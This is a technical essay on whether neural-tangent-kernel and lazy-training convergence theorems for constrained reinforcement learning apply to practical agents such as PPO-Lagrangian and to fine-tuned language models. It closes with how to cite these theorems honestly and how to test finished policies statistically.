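*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) lists similar methods, along with tracking which neurons are active. It adds that networks can learn features in very different ways, so a network that fails these tests may have learned good or bad features.

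An untrained network passes all three tests because nothing in it has changed. Training is lazy only if the predictions changed substantially while the gradients hardly changed, so the engineer also has to report how much the predictions changed.

The kernel test needs a fixed set of inputs because the kernel matrix also changes when the inputs do. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tracked the effective rank of this matrix, which roughly counts the independent ways in which a training step can change the outputs. On grid-world tasks that alternated between a small room and a large one, the rank alternated too, whichever algorithm trained the agent, because a random walk in the larger room visits fewer distinct views. For an actor, the engineer should also compute the kernel before the softmax, since the kernel of the action probabilities changes even in an infinitely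 wide network.

The engineer can compare the network with its linearization in two ways. Evaluating the Taylor expansion around initialization at the trained network's final weights shows whether the expansion is still accurate there. Training a linearized agent from the start shows whether fixed features are enough for the task. The results can differ, because on an easy task a linearized agent may do as well as a network whose features have changed completely. A linearized agent also collects its own data, and a small early difference can send it to another part of the warehouse. Training a linearized critic on the real agent's recorded data removes this difference in data.

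### How little movement the theorems allow

In the July 2026 theorem of Naskar and Aggarwal, the ball's radius R grows as ln T and the width m grows in proportion to T. With T = 10⁶ and all constants set to 1, R is 13.8 and m is a million. A matrix between two hidden layers then has 10¹² entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, so its norm is about a million. Even if all the movement happens in this one matrix, it can move by only about 1.4 parts in 100,000 of its norm. Standard software leaves out the factor 1/√m and uses smaller starting weights instead. This divides the movement and the starting norm by the same number, so the ratio doesn't change.

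This ratio can understate how much a network has changed. If the whole change in the weight matrix is aligned with one input's activations, the layer's output for that input changes by up to R/√m of its size, which is √m times the relative change in the matrix. R is 13.8 throughout the table.

| Width m | Largest relative movement of the matrix | Largest relative change in the layer's output for one input |
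|---|---|---|
| 256 | 5.4% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 0.14% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014% | 1.4% |

At width 256, a weight matrix that moves by only 5% of its norm can still produce very different features. A small change in the weights is therefore weak evidence of lazy training unless the kernel also changes little. Keeping the weights within the ball around initialization does not ensure lazy training at this width either.

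Common optimizers can cover such distances quickly. Adam, the usual choice in deep RL, rescales each gradient by its recent size, so each update moves a weight by up to about the learning rate. PyTorch's default starting weights for a layer with 256 inputs have a typical size of 0.036. At a common learning rate of 0.0003, gradients that keep the same sign would move a weight by 5.4% of that size in about seven updates and by its full size in 120. If the gradients were pure noise, a million updates would still move a typical weight by about 0.3, or eight times its starting size. These estimates are rough, and a decaying learning rate would reduce them, but they suggest that an ordinary agent is unlikely to stay inside the theorem's ball by accident.

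### Agents whose features can and cannot change

*CompleteP for RL* (Lee, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feature learning matters in deep RL as networks grow. It compared two rules for setting a network's starting weights and scaling its connections as its size increases. The NTK parameterization, which the convergence theorems use, suppresses feature learning in large networks, while the CompleteP parameterization preserves it. Both rules can apply to the same architecture.

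The theory behind these rules mostly concerns fixed datasets, whereas an RL agent's data depend on its past actions and can change rapidly. *CompleteP for RL* nevertheless reports the predicted advantage of feature learning. Agents trained with CompleteP learned more efficiently, and optimization settings tuned on smaller networks worked more reliably on larger ones.

This result creates a tradeoff for an engineer who wants a guarantee. The theorems' bounds improve as the critic widens under NTK scaling, but the same scaling suppresses the feature learning that seems to make large agents efficient. However, the comparison concerns learning efficiency rather than constraint violation, so a lazy agent that learns slowly could still keep its costs within the limit.

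A smaller experiment had less clear results. In *Scaling Limits of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained deep Q-networks of various widths on CartPole-v1, a pole-balancing task that gives one point per step. Mean-field scaling, which allows feature learning, gave the highest peak return, 79.6, but training diverged at large widths. NTK scaling reached 72.1 but was numerically ill-conditioned. The maximal update parametrization, which also allows feature learning, never diverged but reached only 49.7.

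Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that optimal control requires feature learning. Their figures support this only weakly, because the lazy agents came within 10% of the best return and one of the two feature-learning methods had the lowest return. The maximum return in CartPole-v1 is 500, so none of these agents had learned the task well.

The linearized network has also done well in at least one harder task, Cheetah, a simulation in which an agent controls six joints to make a running body move as fast as possible. At very large widths, a linearized two-layer network performed similarly to the ordinary one. *From Ticks to Flows* (2026) credits this result to *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025). Fixed features can therefore be enough for a fairly complex control problem. But the 2025 paper analyses a network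 with one trained layer and an output factor of 1/√m, for which NTK theory predicts that the two versions should agree as the width grows. The result doesn't show whether a network with two or three trained layers of 256 neurons is lazy.

*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* replaces the Q-network with its infinite-width kernel and tests it in a small grid world where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. The training loss jumped whenever new data arrived, then fell back to near zero. But an infinite-width kernel can fit any targets on a finite set of distinct states, so the low training loss doesn't show that the kernel generalizes to new states as a finite network would.

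### How the kernel changes during reinforcement learning

Researchers began to use the kernel to study deep RL soon after Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) showed that, to first order, one update with learning rate η changes the vector of Q-values by

η K D (y − Q),

where y holds the targets and D is a diagonal matrix that records how often each state-action pair occurs in the training data. Both K and D change between updates, so the agent applies a slightly different linear rule each time. This requires the network to be nearly linear only over one update, as in the method of Varga and colleagues.

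The 2019 paper measured the kernel K at initialization for networks with one to four hidden layers of 32 to 256 neurons, using 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robots. In deeper networks, an update to one pair had a larger effect on other pairs, relative to its effect on the pair itself. Width had no clear effect on this ratio. Updates spread more in ReLU networks than in networks with sine activations, and during training, the sine networks' updates matched their targets more closely, so the initial kernel helped predict how training would go. However, the sine agents generally performed worse in the standard algorithm, whose settings suited ReLU.

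These measurements cover only random initialization. The paper gives two reasons: divergence usually occurs early in training, and the infinite-width kernel stays constant. The second reason is circular here, because the kernel test is meant to find out whether an agent's kernel stays constant.

*Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, from 2022, found that networks trained on a sequence of targets gradually lose plasticity, the ability to fit new targets quickly. This happened in a broad range of agents and tasks, and the effects were worst where rewards were sparse. The loss is indirect evidence that the kernel changes and training is not lazy, because with a constant kernel the eigenvalues that set the network's learning speed would be the same before and after training. Costs such as collisions are also sparse, so a cost critic may be especially prone to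 losing plasticity.

The same paper reduces the problem by training some of the network's features to stay close to their initial values. This acts somewhat like a soft version of the projection ball, although it restrains features instead of weights. Staying near initialization can therefore help an agent that has to keep learning, even if it limits what the agent can learn about any one task.

*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) describes this trade-off in terms of the kernel. In feature learning, gradient descent specializes the kernel towards the directions that matter for the current task. If this goes too far, the network almost stops learning along other directions. Suppose the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues are 100 and 0.01. The learning rate has to stay below 2/100 = 0.02, or training diverges along the direction with the largest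 eigenvalue. At that rate, halving the error along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue takes about 3,500 updates. A critic that has specialized in predicting shelf scrapes might therefore learn very slowly about a new hazard, such as a wet floor.

*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains why convergence results from supervised learning may fail in RL. Those results rely on random starting weights, which give a sufficiently wide network a kernel matrix of full rank. In RL, the data and targets keep changing, and each new round of fitting starts from the previous solution, where full rank is not guaranteed. For example, if every entry in the kernel matrix for an aisle and a corner is 1, training always changes both predictions by the same amount. If the critic is 1 too high in the aisle and 1 too low at the corner, the two corrections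 cancel and the errors remain.

The two 2026 primal-dual algorithms avoid this problem by resetting their critics to the random starting weights in every round. Practical agents usually keep their critics' weights between rounds, so movement from initialization accumulates throughout training.

Wu and colleagues argue that the kernel matrix may lose rank, but they analyse and track the gradients instead of measuring the matrix. With k episodes in the agent's memory, the latest one makes up 1/k of the training data, so its share of the gradient is 0.1% after 1,000 episodes. Sampling recent data more often improved performance by 17% to 30% in a task where a simulated humanoid has to run. This shows that old data can slow learning, but not how much the kernel contributes.

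### An experiment on constrained agents

None of these studies measured an agent with a cost critic, and results for reward critics may not carry over. If collisions are rare, most of a cost critic's targets are near zero and its weights may barely move for long periods. But the first few collisions produce large TD errors, which may move the weights suddenly. In a primal-dual method, the multiplier λ also changes the actor's objective throughout training.

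An experiment with existing tools could settle the question. An engineer would train one agent with CRPO's switching rule and another with a primal-dual method, each with an ordinary actor, a reward critic and a cost critic. The networks would have two hidden layers, and the engineer would vary their width from 64 to 4,096, using several random seeds for each setting. Training every width under both NTK scaling and a scaling that preserves feature learning would separate the effect of width from that of parameterization.

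Before training, the engineer would fix a probe set of 256 state-action pairs, half of them close to hazards. Every 10,000 steps, the engineer would record the relative movement of each weight matrix and the changes in each network's kernel and predictions on this set. *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025) computed kernels of RL agents at the same interval and on the same number of pairs, in runs of about a million steps. A critic with 30 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 neurons has about 74,000 weights, so its gradients at 256 pairs fill only about 76 megabytes.

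The engineer would then make both comparisons with the linearized network. For a constrained agent, the relevant difference is in estimated cost. Suppose the limit is 5 collisions and CRPO's tolerance is 0.5. If the real critic estimates 5.2 collisions and the linearized critic estimates 5.8, the real agent takes a reward step and the linearized agent takes a cost step. An average error of 0.6 can therefore change the algorithm's decisions, even if the maximum cost is 100. The experiment should also report how often, and by how much, each agent exceeds the limit, since two agents with similar rewards can have very different costs.

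The engineer could also run the practical agent with the projection ball and the critic resets added. If reward and violations stayed about the same, the engineer could deploy that version, which is closer to the algorithm in the theorem. If the ball made the agent much worse, that would be good evidence that the practical agent depends on features the theorem doesn't allow.

### Late training and fine-tuned language models

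Training could also become lazy later on. *Deep Learning versus Kernel Learning* (Fort et al., 2020) tracked the kernels of image classifiers and found that they changed rapidly in the first few passes over the data and more slowly afterwards. The kernel taken 15% to 45% of the way through training was enough to match the fully trained network's performance. If RL agents behave similarly, a theorem could treat early training as feature learning and linearize the network only afterwards. But in RL, the data can change late in training, for instance when a robot discovers a new route.

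Fine-tuned language models are the clearest example of networks that start with useful features. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of a word). In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned by RL with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. They linearized each model's outputs around its weights at the start of fine-tuning, evaluated the linearized model at the final weights, and computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the real and linearized models' predictions.

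| Fine-tuned model | Training | KL divergence from the linearized model | Share of weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | RL, maths | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | RL, code | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | RL, maths | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Polaris-4B-Preview | RL, maths | 0.052 | 79.3% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | supervised, mixed | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | supervised, maths and code | 17.946 | 69.5% |

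The linearized model was much closer to the real one after RL than after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. The internal features also changed less after RL. In a separate test with 256 examples and a 3-billion-parameter model, most kernel values hardly changed under RL, but many changed considerably under supervised fine-tuning.

Nguyen and colleagues think lazy training may explain Mukherjee and colleagues' (2025) finding that RL changes only a small part of a language model's weights. The last column shows that the share of unchanged weights is a poor test of laziness. The supervised Klear model had a larger share of unchanged weights than two of the RL models, yet its linearization was by far the least accurate.

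Supervised fine-tuning can also be nearly linear. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning often follows the kernel at the pretrained weights when the task is to fill in a missing word. The two supervised models in the table clearly left that regime, probably because they were trained much more extensively.

The small divergences after RL do not by themselves establish lazy training, because the table omits the baseline divergence between each model before and after fine-tuning. If that were also about 0.05, the starting model would approximate the final one as well as the linearization does. The kernel measurements are stronger evidence, but a kernel also stays the same when the weights hardly move, so these measurements must also be compared with the change in behaviour.

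A divergence of 0.05 can also be large enough to matter for safety. At that level, the probabilities that the real and linearized models assign to some set of next tokens can differ by up to 0.16. Limits on harmful output apply to whole responses, so the total divergence over a response matters too. If 0.05 is an average per token, the total can reach about 50 over 1,000 tokens, and the two models could then produce quite different responses.

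The approximation can also fail with longer training. When Nguyen and colleagues extended training on hard maths problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linearization began to break down. The model kept improving on problems that its base model had never solved, but it gradually lost the ability to solve easy ones. They suggest that the model has to leave the lazy regime to learn what its existing features represent poorly.

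All of these results concern actors. The RL algorithms in the table, GRPO and its variant DAPO, have no critic and instead compare several answers to the same question. The 2026 primal-dual theorems keep only the critic near its starting weights, so evidence that language-model policies move little concerns the wrong network for those theorems. It is more relevant to CRPO, whose theorem linearizes both the actor and the critic.

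### Starting from pretrained weights

The theorems rely on random initialization, so they would not cover a critic that started from pretrained weights, even if it stayed close to them. In the proofs, random weights ensure that few ReLU neurons start near their switching thresholds, or that the second derivative is small. The random weights also determine which functions the critic can represent. Pretraining may leave many neurons near their thresholds or produce large second derivatives in some directions, and a small change in the weights can then change the gradients a lot.

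In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a language model under a constraint. They had people judge its responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, trained a reward model and a cost model on these judgements, and then used a primal-dual method to maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost within a limit. This is the kind of constrained decision problem the theorems address, except that the networks are pretrained.

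An adapted theorem could replace the assumptions about random weights with a bound on the network's curvature. Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights of the cost critic f, and suppose that for every text the model might produce and all weights within R of θ₀, the gradient has length at most G and the second derivative has size at most H. Taylor's theorem then gives

|f − f_lin| ≤ HR²/2.

The gradient changes by at most HR. If no TD error exceeds δ_max, the difference between the real and linearized updates contributes at most

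2δ_max HR² + 2GHR³

to the distance calculation used to prove that TD converges. This takes the place of the width-dependent error, so the theorem would need no condition on width. With δ_max, G and R all equal to 1, the sum is 4H. Bringing it below 0.01 requires H to be below 0.0025, before the proof divides by 1 − γ.

Such a bound on H is hard to verify. An engineer can measure the curvature at many points in the ball, but the theorem depends on the maximum over every point in the ball, in a space with billions of dimensions. Nguyen and colleagues check the expansion only at the end of a training run. A theorem that required small curvature only along the path of training would be easier to test, although the engineer could apply it only after training.

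The adapted theorem would also need a new bound on the critic approximation error ε_app, because that error now depends on how well the gradients at the pretrained weights can represent the cost. For example, one prompt might ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and another might ask for help making a toxic gas. If the pretrained critic has similar gradients on both, the kernel might be 1 for each prompt with itself and 0.99 between the two. The kernel matrix then has eigenvalues of 1.99 for the sum of the two costs and 0.01 for their difference, so gradient descent learns the average harmfulness of the prompts 199 times as fast as it learns which one is more harmful.

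Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect in a small experiment. They pretrained image classifiers on handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then fine-tuned the classifiers with RL. The more uneven the pretraining data, the less well the starting kernel matched the labels of the rare digits and the longer RL took to learn those digits. A cost critic may have the same difficulty with rare kinds of harm, and it could stay near its pretrained weights simply because it has not yet learned to recognize those harms.

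A proof for Safe RLHF would also have to specify which weights each critic starts from in each round. Resetting a language model's critic to its pretrained weights every round would preserve the linearization but discard everything the critic had learned since pretraining. If training continues from the latest weights instead, the proof has to bound the total movement over all rounds by R.

### Theory that lets the features move

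Mean-field theory also describes wide networks, but it allows their features to change during training. With the output factor 1/m, a network's output is an average over neurons and depends only on how their weights are distributed. As the width grows to infinity, training becomes a gradual change in this distribution. The output is linear in the distribution, which makes proofs of convergence possible even though each neuron can move far from its starting weights. For example, a neuron that initially responds to all 30 of a robot's sensors can learn to respond mainly to the four that predict collisions.

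Two papers apply this approach to RL. In *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?* (2020), Zhang, Cai and colleagues study TD learning and Q-learning with wide two-layer networks. They prove that both methods minimize the projected Bellman error at a sublinear rate and that the features converge to the optimal ones. The projected Bellman error measures the distance between the critic's predictions and the closest approximation of its targets that it can represent.

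*Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extends the analysis to an actor-critic method in which the critic learns by TD and the actor follows a version of PPO. If the critic learns fast enough relative to the actor, the actor converges to a globally optimal policy at a sublinear rate. The critic's features can change during training, but in the proof they stay within a neighbourhood of the initial features.

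The actor-critic theorem describes an infinitely wide network trained in continuous time, and both papers cover only two-layer networks. Applying such results to a finite network of m neurons introduces an error of order 1/√m, and in the standard argument this error grows exponentially with training time. If it grows as eᵗ and training lasts until t = 10, keeping the error to 0.01 requires about 5 trillion neurons. Mean-field theory describes feature learning better than the NTK proofs do, but it doesn't give useful error bounds for networks of practical size.

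Neither paper includes a cost limit. With a fixed penalty λ, a constrained problem becomes an ordinary one with reward r − λc, so the 2021 theorem could apply to each value of λ. But a primal-dual method keeps changing λ while the actor and critics learn. A proof would have to show that the critics stay accurate as the policy responds to each new λ and the critics' own features change.

CRPO's switching argument may be easier to extend, because it has no λ and depends on the critics only through their errors. In principle, any theorem that bounds the error of a feature-learning critic with high probability, for every policy reached in training, could replace Lemma 1. The finite-sample guarantees in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* might be a starting point. The actor is harder to handle, because CRPO's proof relies on both networks keeping the same random features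 throughout training, which lets the actor reproduce each critic's values. If the features change, the actor and critics are no longer guaranteed to share them, and the proof would need another way to show that the actor can update according to the critics' values.

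## What citing such a theorem can support

Suppose an engineer trains a robot with an ordinary safe-RL algorithm and writes in its safety documentation that such algorithms provably keep costs within their limits. The full argument for that claim has six premises.

1. The theorem is correct.
2. The agent runs the algorithm that the theorem analyses.
3. The task and the networks meet the theorem's assumptions.
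4. The weights stay close enough to initialization for the linearized network to describe training.
5. The bound is small at the agent's width and training budget.
6. The quantity in the bound is the harm the engineer cares about.

If all six premises hold, the harm is small. Projection ensures the fourth premise in the analysed algorithm, but that premise needs a separate check when someone argues that an agent without projection is similar enough to that algorithm.

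### A Lagrangian PPO agent

PPO-Lagrangian is a common deep version of the primal-dual method that uses PPO for the policy updates. For example, an agent might have networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, trained with Adam and no projection. PPO limits each policy update by clipping the objective. Once an action's probability has changed by more than a fraction ε, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective.

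For a task, we can use the benchmark in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which has eight simulated control problems at three difficulty levels. In one of them, a small robot drives to a series of goals and incurs costs at hazards. Training lasts 500 million steps, and a policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. The closest theorem is Naskar and Aggarwal's.

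That theorem would probably be correct with small repairs. As published, it sets the minimum length of a critic run too low for one update to remain stable, and its formula for the critic has an extra factor of 1/√m.

The agent doesn't run the analysed algorithm. It takes clipped Adam steps instead of natural gradient steps, keeps its critics' weights between rounds, and learns from many simulated robots in parallel instead of one continuous run. Such details can strongly affect results. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the clipping parameter ε from 0.3 to 0.1 in a block-pushing task, the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. The theorem cannot predict this effect because the analysed algorithm has no clipping. PPO-Lagrangian's costs were much less sensitive and stayed close to the limit under most of the settings tested.

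The theorems' assumptions also fail. Naskar and Aggarwal assume finitely many states and actions, but the benchmark has continuous ones. (A simulator that stores numbers in 32 bits technically has finitely many states, but ergodicity would then require the robot to reach every combination of numbers, including physically impossible ones.) Satheesh and colleagues allow continuous states, but both theorems need a bound on ∇ln π, which is unbounded for the Gaussian policies that PPO normally uses for continuous actions.

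The earlier estimate that Adam could cover the permitted distance in about seven updates suggests that the weights don't stay near initialization, but only measuring this agent's weights would show whether they do.

Satheesh and colleagues' bound is too large to be useful. At width m = 256, its m^(−1/4) term is 0.25 per step. Over a 1,000-step episode, that adds up to 250, which is ten times a limit of 25 per episode. Naskar and Aggarwal's theorem doesn't cover a critic this narrow at this training budget.

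The theorem also bounds the wrong quantity, an average over every policy in training, while the benchmark scores only the last policy. Theorems about discounted costs have a further problem here, because Tomilin and colleagues define the limit in terms of discounted cost but estimate that cost from the undiscounted cost of whole episodes. If costs arise evenly over 1,000 steps, an undiscounted total of 25 corresponds to a discounted total of 2.5 at γ = 0.99. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a more basic warning that a Lagrangian method can violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting, and is not the same as a hard safety filter, which blocks unsafe actions before the robot takes them.

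PPO-Lagrangian nevertheless met the safety limit in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty that Tomilin and colleagues tested, more than any other method, although its rewards were often low. CRPO, which has its own neural-network theorem, met the limit in 14. This doesn't contradict CRPO's theorem, because the tested version also fails several of the theorem's premises. But knowing which algorithm had a theorem would not have helped anyone pick the safer agent in this benchmark.

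### The price of making the premises true

The engineer could change the agent to fit the theorem. For a bound of 0.0025 per step, a tenth of the limit, Naskar and Aggarwal's theorem would require 160,000 rounds of training and critics of width 160,000, assuming the bound has constants of 1 and no logarithms.

| Premise | Change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs the analysed algorithm | replace PPO with the theorem's updates, critic resets and projection | about 3 billion steps in one continuous run |
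| Assumptions hold | use finitely many states and actions, and keep every action's probability above a floor | coarser control and a policy that always acts partly at random |
| Weights stay near initialization | keep the projection and the wide critics | critics that learn almost no new features |
| Bound is small | give each critic 160,000 neurons per layer | about 100 gigabytes for each matrix between hidden layers |
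| Bounded quantity is the relevant harm | deploy the policy from a randomly chosen round | the draw may pick an early, unsafe policy |

The step count is more than six times the benchmark's budget, and taking those steps in one continuous run would make training much slower. The benchmark reaches about a million steps per second by simulating thousands of robots at once. If it simulates 4,000, each takes 250 steps per second, and a single robot would need about five months to complete the run. The theorem could probably be proved for parallel runs, which would remove most of this delay.

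These changes leave two residual errors, ε_app and ε_bias. Each would have to be below about 0.000006 to add no more than 0.0025 to the bound. Even if both were that small, the engineer would have replaced an agent that tested well with an untested one.

### How papers cite these results

Theorists usually state a theorem's conditions somewhere, but some are missing from abstracts and comparison tables. In a table of constrained algorithms, Bai and colleagues list CRPO as needing on the order of 1/((1 − γ)¹³ε⁶) samples and their own method as needing 1/((1 − γ)⁸ε⁴). With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and constant factors of 1, these bounds are 10²⁶ and 10¹⁶ samples.

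The table has no column for width. A footnote gives the condition m = O(T⁴), which means 10⁴⁰ neurons in this example, and explains that this choice of width needs the fewest samples. A reader who skips the footnote will think that the two methods differ mainly in how much data they need. The table also leaves out the approximation error in Bai and colleagues' own result, though their abstract mentions that error.

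Satheesh and colleagues' abstract gives a rate of T^(−1/4) "up to approximation errors induced by the policy and critic classes". It omits the linearization error, a separate term of m^(−1/4). The theorem bounds the average violation over √T rounds, although the abstract calls the violation rate "cumulative". At T = 10⁸, an average violation of 0.01 over 10,000 rounds adds up to 100, and the bound on this total grows with further training.

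The paper's introduction criticizes linear models for missing the "complex, non-linear feature abstractions" of deep RL, but the paper's critic can't learn these either, because its features hardly change during training.

Naskar and Aggarwal are more careful in their abstract. They mention both approximation errors and make clear that the bounds concern averages and expectations. They leave out the projection and the requirement that width grow with T, although they say that the analysis uses the NTK. Their comparison table omits the residual errors for every paper it lists, including their own.

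Experiments can make a theorem look better supported than it is. Xu and colleagues described CRPO's faster drop below its cost limits as "corroborating our theoretical comparison". But that comparison was between two upper bounds, which can't establish a real difference between the methods, and a later analysis by Ding and colleagues closed the gap between the bounds. Xu and colleagues also say their analysis implies similar results for TRPO, because TRPO is a natural policy gradient with an adaptive step size. Their theorem assumes a fixed step size of order 1/√T, so TRPO would need its own proof.

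*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) also draws on near-initialization theory in a safety argument for a practical agent. The agent has a budget of expected future cost. A shield mixes in the safest known action whenever the agent's intended actions would exceed the budget, and a critic estimates the lowest achievable cost after each action. The paper proves that the expected cost exceeds the budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 allows an excess of up to 20, which is twice the limit in most of the paper's experiments.

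The argument that Δ can vanish, and that the excess therefore converges to zero, relies on cited results for very wide Q-networks and on the condition that the network "remains within a neighbourhood of its initialization". But the agent described uses TD3, a standard deep actor-critic algorithm, with no projection to enforce that condition.

Adding a projection would not be enough, because the near-initialization theorems for TD bound only a critic's average squared error, whereas Δ is its largest error. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cite two works for the neural case, but one of them, *FLAMBE*, is about learning representations in low-rank decision problems, not about very wide Q-networks. Their experiments are better evidence. Across six tasks with three random seeds each, the agent rarely exceeded its limits, and then only slightly.

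*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a better model for citing a theorem that doesn't quite apply. It reports policies that ran on a humanoid robot and a small drone. The theory requires unbiased gradient estimates, but the training used biased ones from PPO. The introduction states that the implementation does not meet some of the theory's assumptions, so readers can judge the robots by how they performed.

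Other applied papers cite CRPO as a method to compare against, which requires no theorem. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it "a strong baseline established in 2021". *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) compares it with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the predicted cost of each update. On a simulated walking robot, CRPO earned much more reward than CPO but failed more often during training. CRPO's theorem does not rule this out, because its bound excludes policies that exceeded the tolerance during training.

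These few examples don't show how common each practice is.

### What the theorems do support

The theorems are still worth citing because they show that training can converge, at least for wide networks under the stated assumptions, despite a non-convex objective, targets that depend on the critic's own predictions, and a penalty that keeps changing.

Checking a proof can also expose errors that might go unnoticed in an experiment. For example, the mistake in the March 2026 advantage formula might look like slow learning or bad settings in a benchmark.

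Some of the reasoning behind the theorems probably also applies to PPO-Lagrangian, because it depends on the primal-dual structure and not on linearization. For example, bias in the critic does more damage than noise, so an engineer with a fixed amount of compute has a reason to remove systematic errors from the cost critic before reducing noise in its estimates. The analysis also suggests capping λ according to the Slater margin.

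The theory also makes predictions that an engineer can test. Within a fixed ball, a smooth network's linearization error should halve each time the width quadruples. The engineer could measure this error at widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096. If it doesn't shrink, making the agent wider is not bringing it closer to the setting the theorem describes.

### Three ways to cite the same theorem

The following sentences could all appear in the documentation of the PPO-Lagrangian agent.

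1. "Naskar and Aggarwal proved that a related algorithm with very wide, projected critics approaches its cost limit on average, up to approximation errors. Their theorem does not cover this agent, whose safety we assess by testing."
2. "We chose a Lagrangian method because such methods have convergence guarantees with neural networks."
3. "The agent will respect its cost limit, because Lagrangian methods with neural networks provably converge at a rate of 1/√T."

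The first is justified. It gives the theorem's main conditions and bases the safety claim on something else.

The second may accurately describe the engineer's motive, but "such methods" covers both the theorem's algorithm and the robot's, so many readers will assume the guarantee applies to the robot. Adding "though not for the PPO version used here" would prevent this.

The third inference is unjustified because it needs all six premises, and several are false. A rate of 1/√T describes only how fast a bound shrinks, and an unknown constant can make the bound useless at any realistic T. Even if every constant were known, the theorem would bound an average over training, whereas "will respect" is a claim about the policy the engineer deploys.

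### Checking the finished policy

For a finished policy, the engineer can get a guarantee by running it. Suppose the cost of an episode always lies between 0 and 1, and the engineer runs n independent episodes. Hoeffding's inequality states that the probability of the true mean cost exceeding the observed mean by t or more is at most

exp(−2nt²).

With n = 600 and t = 0.05, this is exp(−3), or just under 5%. After 600 episodes, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the true mean is less than 0.05 above the observed one. A margin of 0.05 in both directions takes 738 episodes, but only the upper side matters for safety. The result holds for a network of any width, no matter how far its weights have moved, as long as the policy and the conditions stay fixed.

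The margin scales with the largest possible cost. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each final policy on 128 episodes, which gives a margin of 0.108 of the cost range. If an episode can cost up to 1,000, the margin is 108, so an engineer could not use Hoeffding's inequality to confirm that a policy meets a limit of 25, even if all 128 episodes had zero cost. Tomilin and colleagues use their sample to compare algorithms, and also train ten agents per method for that purpose. Certifying one policy takes more data. A margin of 5 requires about 60,000 episodes, or 60 million steps if each episode lasts 1,000 steps, which takes about a minute to simulate at the benchmark's top speed. If the observed mean is then 20 or less, the engineer can be 95% confident that the policy meets the limit.

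Counting the episodes that exceed the limit can require less testing. If none of 600 episodes exceeds it, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 0.5% of all episodes would.

Choosing among policies weakens the guarantee, because the best score may be due to luck. If the engineer tests ten policies on 600 episodes each and deploys the best, the margin rises from 0.05 to about 0.066. Testing the chosen policy again on 600 new episodes restores the original margin.

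The test covers one policy under one set of conditions. If the robot keeps learning after the test, or someone rearranges the warehouse shelves, the result no longer applies. A test in simulation doesn't cover the physical robot, and testing that robot risks real collisions. As with the test of the Slater condition, ruling out rare accidents can take millions of episodes. The test also doesn't measure any harm that the cost function leaves out.

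A check that needs a finished policy cannot limit the harm done during training. A theorem with a usable bound on that harm would therefore be valuable. Without one, an engineer who trains on a physical robot needs another safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous actions.
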